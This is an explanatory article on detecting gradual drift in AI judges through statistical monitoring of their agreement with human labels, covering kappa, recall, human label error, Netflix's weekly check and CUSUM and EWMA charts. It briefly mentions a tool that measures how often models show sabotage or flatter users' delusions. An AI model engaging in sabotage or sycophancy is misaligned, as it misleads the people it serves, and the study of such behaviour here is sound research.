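# Detecting gradual drift in AI evaluators with sequential change-point methods

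## AI judges, human labels and the ways agreement declines

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that grades outputs in place of a human reviewer. The outputs usually come from other language models. Some judges answer pass or fail, others give a mark on a scale, and many compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Before relying on a judge, a team normally has people grade a sample of the items the judge has graded, then counts how often the verdicts match. The human verdicts are called human labels, and the share of items on which judge and human differ is the disagreement rate.

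The disagreement rate can rise after the check, and a team that has stopped collecting human labels can't directly detect the rise. Sequential change-point methods are designed for this sort of problem. They come from industrial quality control, where inspectors wanted to know as early as possible that a production line had gone wrong. They update a measure of the evidence for a change with every new observation and raise an alarm once it passes a set level. For an AI judge, the observations are a small, continuing stream of human labels.

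### Why teams use judges, and what a single check tells them

Teams use AI judges mostly because there is too much output for people to review. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short messages telling members why the service recommends a title. Netflix's system produced hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, far more than human reviewers could read.

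Human grading of long documents is slow even when there are few to grade. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that experts needed over an hour on average to grade one comparison in OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which includes legal documents and slide decks. Their experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. AI judges are also much cheaper. Li (2026) estimates in *Who Drifted* that one call to a strong judge costs about $0.0016 for a short item, so 100,000 verdicts would cost roughly $156.

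Safety researchers also rely on AI judges. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations to measure how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or flattering a user's delusions. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. To check candidate judges, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the rankings. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This is a sensible check for a tool at release, but the 0.86 applies only to one judge with one set of instructions on 40 conversations.

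Such a result may not carry over to other items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on several standard test sets. On MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with expert preferences, the judges matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of items, excluding ties. Their results varied more widely on JudgeBench, which leans towards mathematics, coding and analysis. GPT-4.1 fell from 83.0% to 75.1% and Llama 3.3 70B from 84.1% to 66.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 84.8% to 95.6%. Part of this variation comes from the labels, since JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct and MT-Bench records which one people preferred. Still, nobody could have predicted the JudgeBench figures from the MT-Bench figures alone. An agreement rate depends on the judge, the items and the human standard, and any of these can change after the check.

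### Three sources of decline

The judge itself may change. Most teams reach their judge through a provider's API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that providers alter their models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. It also cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that existing audits cost too much to run regularly, so most model updates go unmonitored.

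A team can ask for a fixed, dated version of a model, but this only postpones the change until the provider retires that version. OpenAI's developer documentation lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and the company emails affected customers before a shutdown. In the thread *Clarification needed* on the company's forum, a user quoted the schedule for GPT-5, under which the version dated August 2025 stops working on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.5 is the recommended replacement. Teams also change their own judges, sometimes without thinking of it as a change, when they reword the prompt or rewrite the code that extracts a verdict from the model's reply.

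In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are better by holding the candidate answers fixed and swapping the judge. Between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 family, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 judge they tested raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, but left it at 77–78% on PandaLM, a broader set. Two judges with equal accuracy can also err on different items, so a swap may matter to a team even when average accuracy does not change.

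The items may change while the judge stays the same, because new topics arrive or the team upgrades the system that the judge grades. After an upgrade, agreement can decline because the product got better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated such an upgrade. They trained three models to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models, then tested them on pairs written by newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell for every model and every training method. Retraining on the newer answers recovered up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training data. These were fairly small models trained specifically as judges, and a large general-purpose model might lose less accuracy. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that look for harmful content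 also lose accuracy on models and topics unlike those in their original validation.

Finally, the human standard may change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for people revising their standards as they grade more outputs. In its study of nine developers, two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. An unchanged judge that had matched their early labels would have disagreed with their later ones. Some revisions are deliberate. At Netflix, writing experts amend the labelling guidelines when reviewers keep running into the same unforeseen problem.

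The best measurement of this effect comes from Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would return. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no common shift. Individual raters were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect repetition). Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

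This is better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards move in one direction. The difference matters for monitoring because steady inconsistency is already part of the disagreement rate on the day of the check. Drift is a lasting change in how the judge's verdicts relate to human verdicts, whichever of the sources produced it.

### When the judged system gets worse

A real fall in the judged system's quality can lower the judge's scores without reducing its agreement with human reviewers. Suppose that the reviewers and the judge each fail 20% of a chatbot's answers and disagree on 15% of all answers. If a bad update doubles the failures, both now fail 40% and may still disagree on 15%. The judge's lower scores are correct, but a team that watches only its average score cannot tell this case from one in which the judge has become stricter. Li sets out to resolve this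 ambiguity. A team can also miss a real fall in quality if the judge becomes more lenient at the same time, because the average score can stay steady.

A fall in output quality can also raise the disagreement rate, even if the judge hasn't changed. For example, a judge might wrongly fail 10% of the outputs humans would pass and wrongly pass 30% of those humans would fail. If humans fail a quarter of all outputs, the disagreement rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. If quality falls until humans fail half of them, the rate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. It would stay the same only if the judge erred equally often on both kinds of output. A rise in disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that anyone altered the judge.

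### Watching labels as they arrive

An ordinary statistical test leads to a single decision, based on a sample whose size is fixed in advance. In sequential monitoring, the team decides after every label (or every weekly batch) whether to carry on or raise an alarm. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, defines the alarm time as the first time t at which a statistic W<sub>t</sub>, computed from all the observations so far, exceeds a threshold b. Monitors differ mainly in how they compute W<sub>t</sub>. The threshold sets how much evidence the team requires before raising an alarm.

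The baseline for the statistic is the judge's disagreement rate when the team accepted it for use. The change point is when drift begins. A false alarm is an alarm without any drift, and a monitor's average run length is the mean number of labels or weeks before it raises one. Detection delay is the number of labels or weeks from the change point to the alarm.

Raising b makes false alarms rarer but delays longer, so a team has to weigh one against the other. False alarms take up staff time, and after enough of them people stop responding. Delay lets bad verdicts accumulate. If a judge scores 100,000 items a week and its disagreement rate has risen by ten points, each week of delay adds about 10,000 verdicts that a human reviewer would have reversed.

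### A running example

The example from here on is a hypothetical team whose AI judge disagrees with human reviewers on 15% of items at baseline, a realistic rate for a good judge given the MT-Bench results of Norman and colleagues. Humans label 50 randomly chosen items a week. At some point the disagreement rate rises to 25%, all at once in one version of the example and by half a percentage point a week over 20 weeks in the other.

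Sampling error makes drift hard to detect from a single week's disagreement rate. For a true rate p and n labels, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 50, this is about five percentage points (0.0505) at p = 0.15 and about six at p = 0.25. The team wants to detect a change of ten points, which is only about twice the standard error for a single week.

The team should expect 7.5 disagreements in a baseline week and 12.5 in a week after the full rise. If it sees 12, the usual 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 12% to 36%, which includes both the baseline rate of 15% and the 25% rate after the rise. About one baseline week in sixteen has 12 or more disagreements by chance alone, and about a quarter of weeks after the rise have 10 or fewer.

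The team could still adopt a simple rule, such as raising an alarm in any week with at least 13 disagreements. The binomial distribution gives the performance of this rule and of stricter versions, assuming that labels are independent and that the team knows its baseline exactly:

| Disagreements needed for an alarm | Average run length | Chance of an alarm in any one week at 25% | Mean delay after a jump to 25% |
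|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 50 | 33 weeks | 49% | 2.0 weeks |
| 14 of 50 | 76 weeks | 36% | 2.8 weeks |
| 15 of 50 | 189 weeks | 25% | 4.0 weeks |
| 16 of 50 | about 510 weeks | 16% | 6.1 weeks |

The first rule looks quick, but it has about an 80% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year with no drift. The last rule would raise a false alarm about once in ten years, but it takes an average of six weeks, or about 300 labels, to detect a ten-point jump.

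The slow climb is harder to detect. Four weeks in, the true disagreement rate is 17%, and the expected count has risen only from 7.5 to 8.5. The chance of reaching 13 that week is about 7%, compared with 3% if there were no drift.

Both rules use only the current week's labels. Three consecutive weeks with 11 or 12 disagreements would trigger neither rule, although such a run is very unlikely at baseline. Pooling four weeks of labels would cut the standard error to 2.5 points, but for the first month after a jump, the pool would still contain labels from before it, diluting the change.

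## Measuring agreement between a judge and humans

The weekly rules in the running example count disagreements, which is the simplest way to compare a judge with human reviewers. Teams also use other measures, which respond to different changes. Some can hold steady while a judge gets worse, and others can fall sharply even though the judge is grading exactly as before.

### Measures for verdicts and scores

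Raw agreement is the fraction of outputs on which the judge and the humans give the same verdict. It counts all disagreements equally, whether the judge passed a bad output or failed a good one.

Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of items at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa is (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>C</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>C</sub>), where p<sub>A</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>C</sub> is the agreement expected if the two graders gave verdicts independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

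Recall on each class separates the two kinds of error. Fail-recall is the share of human-failed items that the judge also fails, and pass-recall is the share of human-passed items that it also passes. Kong and colleagues track both at Netflix. When they tune a judge, they weight fail-recall three times as heavily as pass-recall, because members see any bad message the judge lets through.

The signed score gap is the judge's average score minus the humans' average score on the same items. For pass/fail verdicts, a team can use the difference between the two fail rates.

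The table below shows how these measures respond to two kinds of drift. At baseline, humans fail 20% of outputs, and the judge wrongly passes 7.5% of all outputs and wrongly fails another 7.5%. When the judge becomes lenient, it wrongly passes 13% and wrongly fails 2%. When it becomes erratic, each kind of error rises to 12.5%.

| Measure | Baseline | Lenient judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
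| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Fail-recall | 62.5% | 35% | 37.5% |
| Pass-recall | 91% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Judge's fail rate minus humans' | 0 | −11 points | 0 |

Raw agreement does not detect the lenient judge at all, although that judge now passes almost two-thirds of the outputs that humans would fail. The signed gap misses the erratic judge because that judge's extra errors cancel out. A team can track both measures using the same labels.

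Fail-recall catches both cases, but it uses only the items that humans failed. With 50 labels a week and a 20% failure rate, that is about ten items a week, and the standard error of a weekly fail-recall is about 15 percentage points. Recall can also stay level if a judge gets worse on one topic and better on another. None of the measures in the table detects a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. This matters at Netflix, where the system that writes the messages revises them according to the judge's reason. Kong and colleagues therefore also track how often the judge fails a message that humans failed and gives a matching reason.

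For marks on a scale, the usual statistic is quadratically weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 − q<sub>o</sub>/q<sub>c</sub>, where q<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the two marks for an item and q<sub>c</sub> is what that average would be if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Weighted kappa is good for detecting when a judge starts making large errors, but it barely changes after a small, uniform shift. Suppose judge and human marks both have a standard deviation of two points and a correlation of 0.8. If the judge becomes half a point more generous on every item, weighted kappa falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. By contrast, the average signed gap between judge and human marks moves by half a point, which is almost three times its standard error with 50 labels.

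### How kappa can fall without drift

Kappa depends on both how well the judge grades and how common failures are. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the outputs that humans pass and 90% of those they fail. If half of all outputs are failures, raw agreement is 90%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80.

Now suppose that the judged system improves until only 5% of its outputs are failures, while the judge keeps the same accuracy on both classes. Raw agreement is still 90%. But the judge now fails 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824. Kappa drops to 0.076/0.176, or about 0.43. The signed gap also rises from zero to nine points, because the judge now has many more good outputs to fail by mistake.

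Netflix's benchmark was about 54% failures by design, while failures were far rarer among the messages its system actually generated. A team that measured kappa on such a benchmark and then on live outputs could easily see a large drop on the first day because of the difference in failure rates.

Kappa can also fail to drop when the judge gets worse. If failures later returned to half of all outputs while the judge's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, kappa would be 0.44, slightly higher than before. A team watching only kappa would not notice that the judge's error rate had nearly tripled.

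Some researchers choose kappa because they expect unbalanced classes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, prefers it to another common score on the grounds that it handles imbalance robustly. Kappa does expose a judge that passes everything. If 5% of outputs are failures, that judge would have 95% raw agreement but a kappa of zero. Kappa is much less useful for comparing two periods with different failure rates.

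Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, instead. It doesn't depend on the failure rate, and in the example above it stays at 90%. They also describe two judges tested on a set with 8.3% violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other items, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues were choosing judges for comparing AI models, and they assume that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. A monitor has to check that assumption. It should also track the two recalls separately, because a gain on one class can offset a loss on the other in the average.

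### How the choice of items can look like drift

Testing organisations have studied a closely related problem in exam marking. When they reuse a question in a later year, they have the new raters rescore some of the old answers to check that standards haven't changed. They often don't choose these answers purely at random, because a random sample might contain too few with a rare score. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023), a report from the American testing organisation ETS, shows how this way of sampling affects kappa.

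In their example, answers receive a score of 0 or 1. Of the answers first scored 1, 90% get a 1 again, and of those first scored 0, 60% get a 0 again. These rates never change, so there is no drift. Only the mix of answers selected for rescoring changes:

| Rescored answers with an original score of 1 | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (same as the original mix) | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |
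| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |

Raw agreement and kappa even move in opposite directions. Over a much larger set of simulated cases, kappa on the rescored answers exceeded its original value by at most 0.033 but fell almost 0.8 below it in the worst cases. Most of the errors would therefore be false alarms, which could lead to needless retraining of raters. Quadratically weighted kappa also changed with the mix.

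One statistic, the odds ratio, is 13.5 for all three mixes. It is the odds that an answer first scored 1 gets a second score of 1, divided by the odds that an answer first scored 0 does. However, it measures how strongly two sets of scores are associated, not how often they match, and McClellan and colleagues found no clear best way to apply it to scales with more than two marks.

Paired t-tests, which check whether the average score has risen or fallen, have the same weakness. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives three examples with 100 answers each, scored 1 or 2. In each example, the second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the first score was. When the original scores are evenly split, the t-statistic is 0, and a team would conclude that nothing had changed. The t-statistic is 6.83 when 90 of the original scores were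 2s and −4.66 when 80 were 1s, so a team would conclude that scoring had shifted strongly, but in opposite directions in the two cases.

The cause is regression to the mean. Some answers get a high first score by luck, so a sample of high-scoring answers will tend to score lower the second time. The same thing happens if a team mostly sends humans the items that its judge failed. The judge failed some of them by mistake, so the humans will look more lenient than the judge even if both have the same fail rate overall.

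Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by comparing scores only among answers that received the same first score. In the first year, a second rater also scores a sample of the answers. For each possible first score, the analyst uses an ordinary two-group test to compare that year's second scores with the new raters' scores. The analyst then combines the results, giving more weight to the first scores that were more common originally.

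They tested this approach in 78,750 simulated conditions, running each 1,000 times. When nothing had changed, paired tests gave far too many false alarms if the sample contained equal numbers of each score, but worked properly if it matched the original distribution. The best of the new tests gave false alarms about 2% of the time under every sampling plan and detected real changes 79% of the time on average. That average includes samples of up to 1,000 answers and some very large shifts. Detection was weaker with 50 answers, the smallest sample they tried. A version that used only the order of the scores did almost as well, so the choice of test statistic mattered much less than comparing within each original score.

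This method suits a fixed set of old answers better than a stream of new ones. For new answers, the share of the judge's fail verdicts that humans confirm depends on how common failures are. In the kappa example, that share drops from 90% to 32% although the judge doesn't change. The running example avoids the sampling problem because its team picks items at random. A team that oversamples some items has to weight them, and should at least keep its sampling plan the same from week to week.

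### Errors in the human labels

So far we have treated the human verdict as correct, but reviewers make mistakes too. If the judge is wrong on a share d of items and humans independently err on a share e, they disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. The observed disagreement rate is then e + d(1 − 2e). If humans err on 10% of items and the judge's true error rate rises from 15% to 25%, the disagreement rate rises from 22% to 30%.

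The shift has shrunk from ten points to eight, and the labels are also noisier. A rough measure of the information in each label is the squared shift divided by the baseline variance, p(1 − p). It falls from 0.078 to 0.037, so the team needs about twice as many labels for the same evidence. With perfect labels, an alarm at 14 disagreements out of 50 had an average run length of 76 weeks and a mean delay of 2.8 weeks. With these human errors, the nearest equivalent is an alarm at 18, which has an average run length of 59 weeks and a mean delay of 4.6 weeks. (In the running example, 15% and 25% are the observed rates, with any human error already included.)

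Changes in human error can also look like drift in the judge. If the judge's error rate stays at 15% but the reviewers' rises from 10% to 20% because they are tired or poorly trained, observed disagreement rises to 29%. If the judge and reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement will understate the judge's true error rate.

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans themselves. In the validation of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, pairs of humans agreed on 88.9% of items, while the judge agreed with individual humans 86.7% of the time. If the humans erred independently, 88.9% agreement would imply an error rate of about 6% each. Other tasks are much harder. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.54 between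 two experts on one question and 0.52 between the judge and an expert. The judge's kappa looks poor on its own, but it is close to the kappa between the experts.

This comparison doesn't fully correct for human error. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) simulated 10,000 exam answers with known true scores and compared one fixed set of machine scores with the average of two human raters. The correlation was 0.69 when the raters were unreliable and 0.86 when they were reliable. The difference between human-human and human-machine agreement also varied widely, so subtracting one from the other did not correct for rater error. Loukina and colleagues instead use a sample scored by two people to estimate the size of the human error, then estimate how well the machine predicts an error-free score. This works for random errors but can't remove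 a bias that all the raters share. Regularly double-labelling a few items during monitoring would also show whether the reviewers had become less consistent.

Another option is to have several people label every item and take the majority verdict. With three independent raters who each err 10% of the time, the majority errs only 2.8% of the time. But labelling three items once each gives more information than labelling one item three times. In the example above, it gives nearly twice as much evidence for telling the two rates apart, by the standard measure. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for choosing the better of two classifiers, showing that one label per item is usually best when the labelling budget is large enough. This result can fail if new items are expensive to obtain, or if the human errors happen to favour the worse classifier.

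A team should also avoid switching between single labels and majority labels partway through. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree more with the majority of three people than with the individuals. In the example, switching to majority labels would by itself lower baseline disagreement from 22% to about 17%, which could hide part of a real decline in agreement.

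### Netflix's weekly rule

Netflix has published an unusually complete rule for monitoring a judge in use. Each week, Kong and colleagues draw about 300 messages, with a fixed share each for messages the judge passed at once, passed after revision, and rejected for good. They favour newly added titles, where they expect drift to appear first. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

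They then score the judge and each individual rater against that majority on fail-recall, pass-recall and agreement on reasons. They raise an alert if the judge's score on any of these measures is more than two standard deviations of the raters' scores below the raters' average. They apply this rule to the full sample and to new titles alone. After an alert, they would retune the judge's instructions and have a person review the result before using it.

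The threshold adapts to the difficulty of the sample. If a week's messages are hard to judge, the raters will differ more and the threshold will allow the judge more error. No alert fired on any measure in the five-week test, so the test can't show how quickly the rule would catch a judge that had drifted.

The alert line may not work well because three raters are too few to estimate a standard deviation. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate will fall between 16% and 192% of the true value in 95% of weeks. With a true standard deviation of four points, the alert line could be one point below the average rater in one week and 15 points below in another. A judge that performed like a typical rater would trigger a false alarm in about 11% of weeks on each measure.

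The raters also have an advantage over the judge because each of them has a vote in the majority they are scored against. Suppose that three raters and the judge all err independently on 10% of items. Each rater will match the majority 91% of the time, but the judge, which has no vote, will match it only 87.8% of the time. If the raters are equally skilled, their scores on 300 items will typically have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which puts the alert line about 3.5 points below their average. The judge's expected score is already 3.2 points below that average before any drift has occurred. Netflix's clean record suggests that its judge matched the majority better than this, or that its raters' scores varied more.

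*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out one annotator at a time. It scores both the judge and the excluded annotator against the remaining annotators, so neither one's labels count toward the standard. The method needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks that disagreement within the panel grows by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Both tests are for deciding whether to accept a judge initially, but Netflix could use the leave-one-out comparison in its weekly check.

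Netflix's rule also compares the judge only with the current week's raters, not with the judge's own baseline. If the judge starts with a fail-recall of 95% and the raters average 90% with a spread of four points, the judge can lose 13 points before the rule triggers an alert. It can lose more if the raters become less consistent.

Like a simple weekly count of disagreements, Netflix's rule uses only the current week's labels. A judge could score just above the alert line for ten consecutive weeks without triggering an alert. Netflix collects at least 900 individual ratings a week, but a team with only 50 labels a week, as in the running example, needs the evidence from earlier weeks too.

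## The CUSUM monitor and the price of fewer false alarms

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the standard way to pool evidence across weeks without letting old labels dilute it. It keeps a running score that rises with each disagreement between judge and human, falls a little with each agreement, and never drops below zero. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

### From likelihood ratio to running score

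The size of each step depends on how well one label distinguishes the baseline disagreement rate of 15% from the drifted rate of 25%. A disagreement is 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 times as likely at the drifted rate as at the baseline rate, and an agreement is 0.75/0.85 = 0.88 times as likely. These likelihood ratios multiply across independent labels, so it is easier to add their logarithms, which are +0.511 for a disagreement and −0.125 for an agreement.

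If the team knew when drift might have begun, it could add up the logarithms from that label onwards and treat a large total as evidence of drift. It doesn't know, so it tries every possible starting point k and keeps the largest total. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, write this as

W<sub>t</sub> = max<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i=k…t</sub> ln( f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) / f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) )

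where f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities of label x<sub>i</sub> before and after the change. One of the options is that drift hasn't begun yet, which gives a total of zero, so W<sub>t</sub> can't be negative. When a new label arrives, all the totals change by the same amount. The team therefore needs to remember only the last score:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub>), starting from W<sub>0</sub> = 0

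Here z<sub>t</sub> is +0.511 or −0.125. Ten labels might go as follows:

| Label | Verdicts | Step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | −0.125 | 0 (floor) |
| 2 | disagree | +0.511 | 0.511 |
| 3 | agree | −0.125 | 0.386 |
| 4 | agree | −0.125 | 0.261 |
| 5 | agree | −0.125 | 0.135 |
| 6 | agree | −0.125 | 0.010 |
| 7 | agree | −0.125 | 0 (floor) |
| 8 | disagree | +0.511 | 0.511 |
| 9 | disagree | +0.511 | 1.022 |
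| 10 | agree | −0.125 | 0.896 |

Five agreements are enough to cancel the disagreement at label 2. Without the floor, a long period of good performance would build up a large negative total, and new evidence of drift would have to cancel all of it before the team noticed the drift.

At baseline, the score falls by an average of 0.0298 per label, so it keeps returning to zero. At a disagreement rate of 25%, it rises by an average of 0.0338 per label. The average change is zero at a disagreement rate of 19.7%.

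A threshold of about 4.8 gives one false alarm every two years on average. Starting from zero, the score would reach this threshold after ten disagreements in a row. A lower disagreement rate can also raise an alarm if it persists. A week with 12 disagreements out of 50 adds 1.37 to the score, so four such weeks in a row would be enough.

Since a disagreement counts about four times as much as an agreement, the team can use whole numbers instead. It adds 4 points for a disagreement, subtracts 1 for an agreement and raises an alarm at 37. This version behaves almost identically and fits in one column of a spreadsheet.

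The same method works for any yes/no event. A CUSUM of disagreements would miss the lenient judge described earlier because its raw agreement didn't change. But wrongly passed outputs rose from 7.5% to 13% of the total, and a separate CUSUM for them would detect the change after about 190 labels, or just under four weeks, at the same rate of one false alarm every two years.

Running two charts means more false alarms. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives the rule that the false-alarm rates add for a pair of charts that detect shifts in opposite directions. The same rule is a good approximation here, so two charts that each produce one false alarm every two years would together produce about one a year.

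### Shewhart and EWMA charts

The weekly rules in the running example are Shewhart charts, named after Walter Shewhart, who developed them for factories in the 1920s. They compare only the latest measurement or batch with a limit, as Netflix's weekly check does.

These charts are good at catching large, sudden changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart has the best possible chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. But if the change is too small to show up at once, the chart does not combine evidence from the weeks that follow. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that a Shewhart chart is a special case of the CUSUM, in which the team subtracts so much from each measurement that any score above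 zero counts as an alarm.

Some teams try to avoid the problem by testing a rolling window of recent labels each time a new label arrives. This uses more data, but with an ordinary significance threshold it produces too many false alarms. In an experiment by Li, it raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams.

The EWMA chart, or exponentially weighted moving average, is a better alternative. Each week it moves the old average part of the way towards the new result:

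Z<sub>i</sub> = (1 − λ)Z<sub>i−1</sub> + λY<sub>i</sub>

With λ = 0.1, this week's disagreement rate gets 10% of the weight, last week's gets 9%, the week before's gets 8.1%, and so on. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, use this value of λ with limits that give an average run length of 200. In the running example, their upper limit on the smoothed disagreement rate would be about 17.8%. If the disagreement rate jumps to 25%, the expected smoothed rate is 16.0% in the first week, 16.9% in the second, 17.7% in the third and 18.4% in the fourth.

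An EWMA has no floor, so a run of unusually low rates can delay an alarm. If the smoothed rate were 13% when the judge drifted, it would take about five weeks to cross the limit instead of four. But Zwetsloot and Woodall report a general consensus that CUSUM and EWMA charts perform similarly when the baseline is known, and which is faster depends on the size of the change. A team with a working EWMA has little reason to replace it, although the CUSUM is easier to analyse for yes/no labels and has stronger guarantees.

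### From factories to automated essay scoring

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Shewhart and Page both wanted schemes that were easy to use and worked well. Neither set out to find a provably optimal one, and the proofs of optimality came decades later.

Industry adopted the method on a large scale. Saccucci and colleagues report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs daily. DuPont usually started each one halfway to the threshold so it would react quickly if the process was already off target or a repair hadn't worked.

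This head start would suit a team that has just retuned its judge. In the points version, starting at 18 instead of zero cuts the mean detection delay from 121 labels to 77 if the new judge already disagrees with humans on 25% of items. If the judge is fine, the average time to the first false alarm falls by only about 5%.

Page's chart works for many kinds of measurement. Reynolds and Stoumbos developed the Bernoulli CUSUM, the version for individual yes/no results, in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously* (1999). Its first major use outside industry was in surgery, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). Researchers tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable baseline. Monitoring a judge is a similar problem, with few observations, yes/no outcomes and a strong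 need to avoid false accusations.

The closest precedent for AI judges is at ETS, which uses software to score essays and spoken answers. In *The Use of Quality Control and Data Mining Techniques*, von Davier (2012) explains why ETS turned to methods from manufacturing. Its older checks worked for tests given a few times a year, but they weren't always adequate once testing became almost continuous and scores arrived quickly. She reviews Shewhart charts, CUSUMs and other change-point models, and describes this kind of analysis of test scores as relatively new.

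ETS then applied the idea to the scoring itself. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposed several ways to monitor e-rater, the essay scorer ETS used alongside human raters on the TOEFL and GRE. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) did the same for SpeechRater, ETS's speech scorer, using Shewhart charts.

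Both projects monitored the humans as well as the software. Wang and von Davier had good reason to, since there was already evidence that human raters differed in severity and scored inconsistently. ETS researchers also studied whether changes in agreement between e-rater and human raters could serve as a monitoring signal. The running example tracks the same quantity.

### Average run length, worst-case delay and optimality

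The gaps between false alarms vary a lot around the average run length. For a CUSUM they roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a monitor with an average run length of two years has about a 39% chance of raising a false alarm in any given year. Given enough time, it will certainly raise one, so a team that wants to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm needs a different kind of monitor.

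Delay is harder to define because it depends on what happened before the change. If the score was already high by chance, the alarm will come sooner. In a 1971 paper, Gary Lorden solved this by using the worst-case delay. He defined it as the largest mean number of labels between the change and the alarm, across every possible change point and every possible history before it.

A CUSUM takes longest on average to detect drift when its score is zero as the drift begins. In the points version, the mean delay is then 121 labels, compared with about 109 when averaged over the scores typical at baseline, so the worst case isn't very pessimistic. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) also found that the timing of a change made little difference. With a baseline rate of 20%, its CUSUM took an average of 58.8 observations to detect the smallest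 change when the change came at observation 300, and 58.2 when it came at observation 50.

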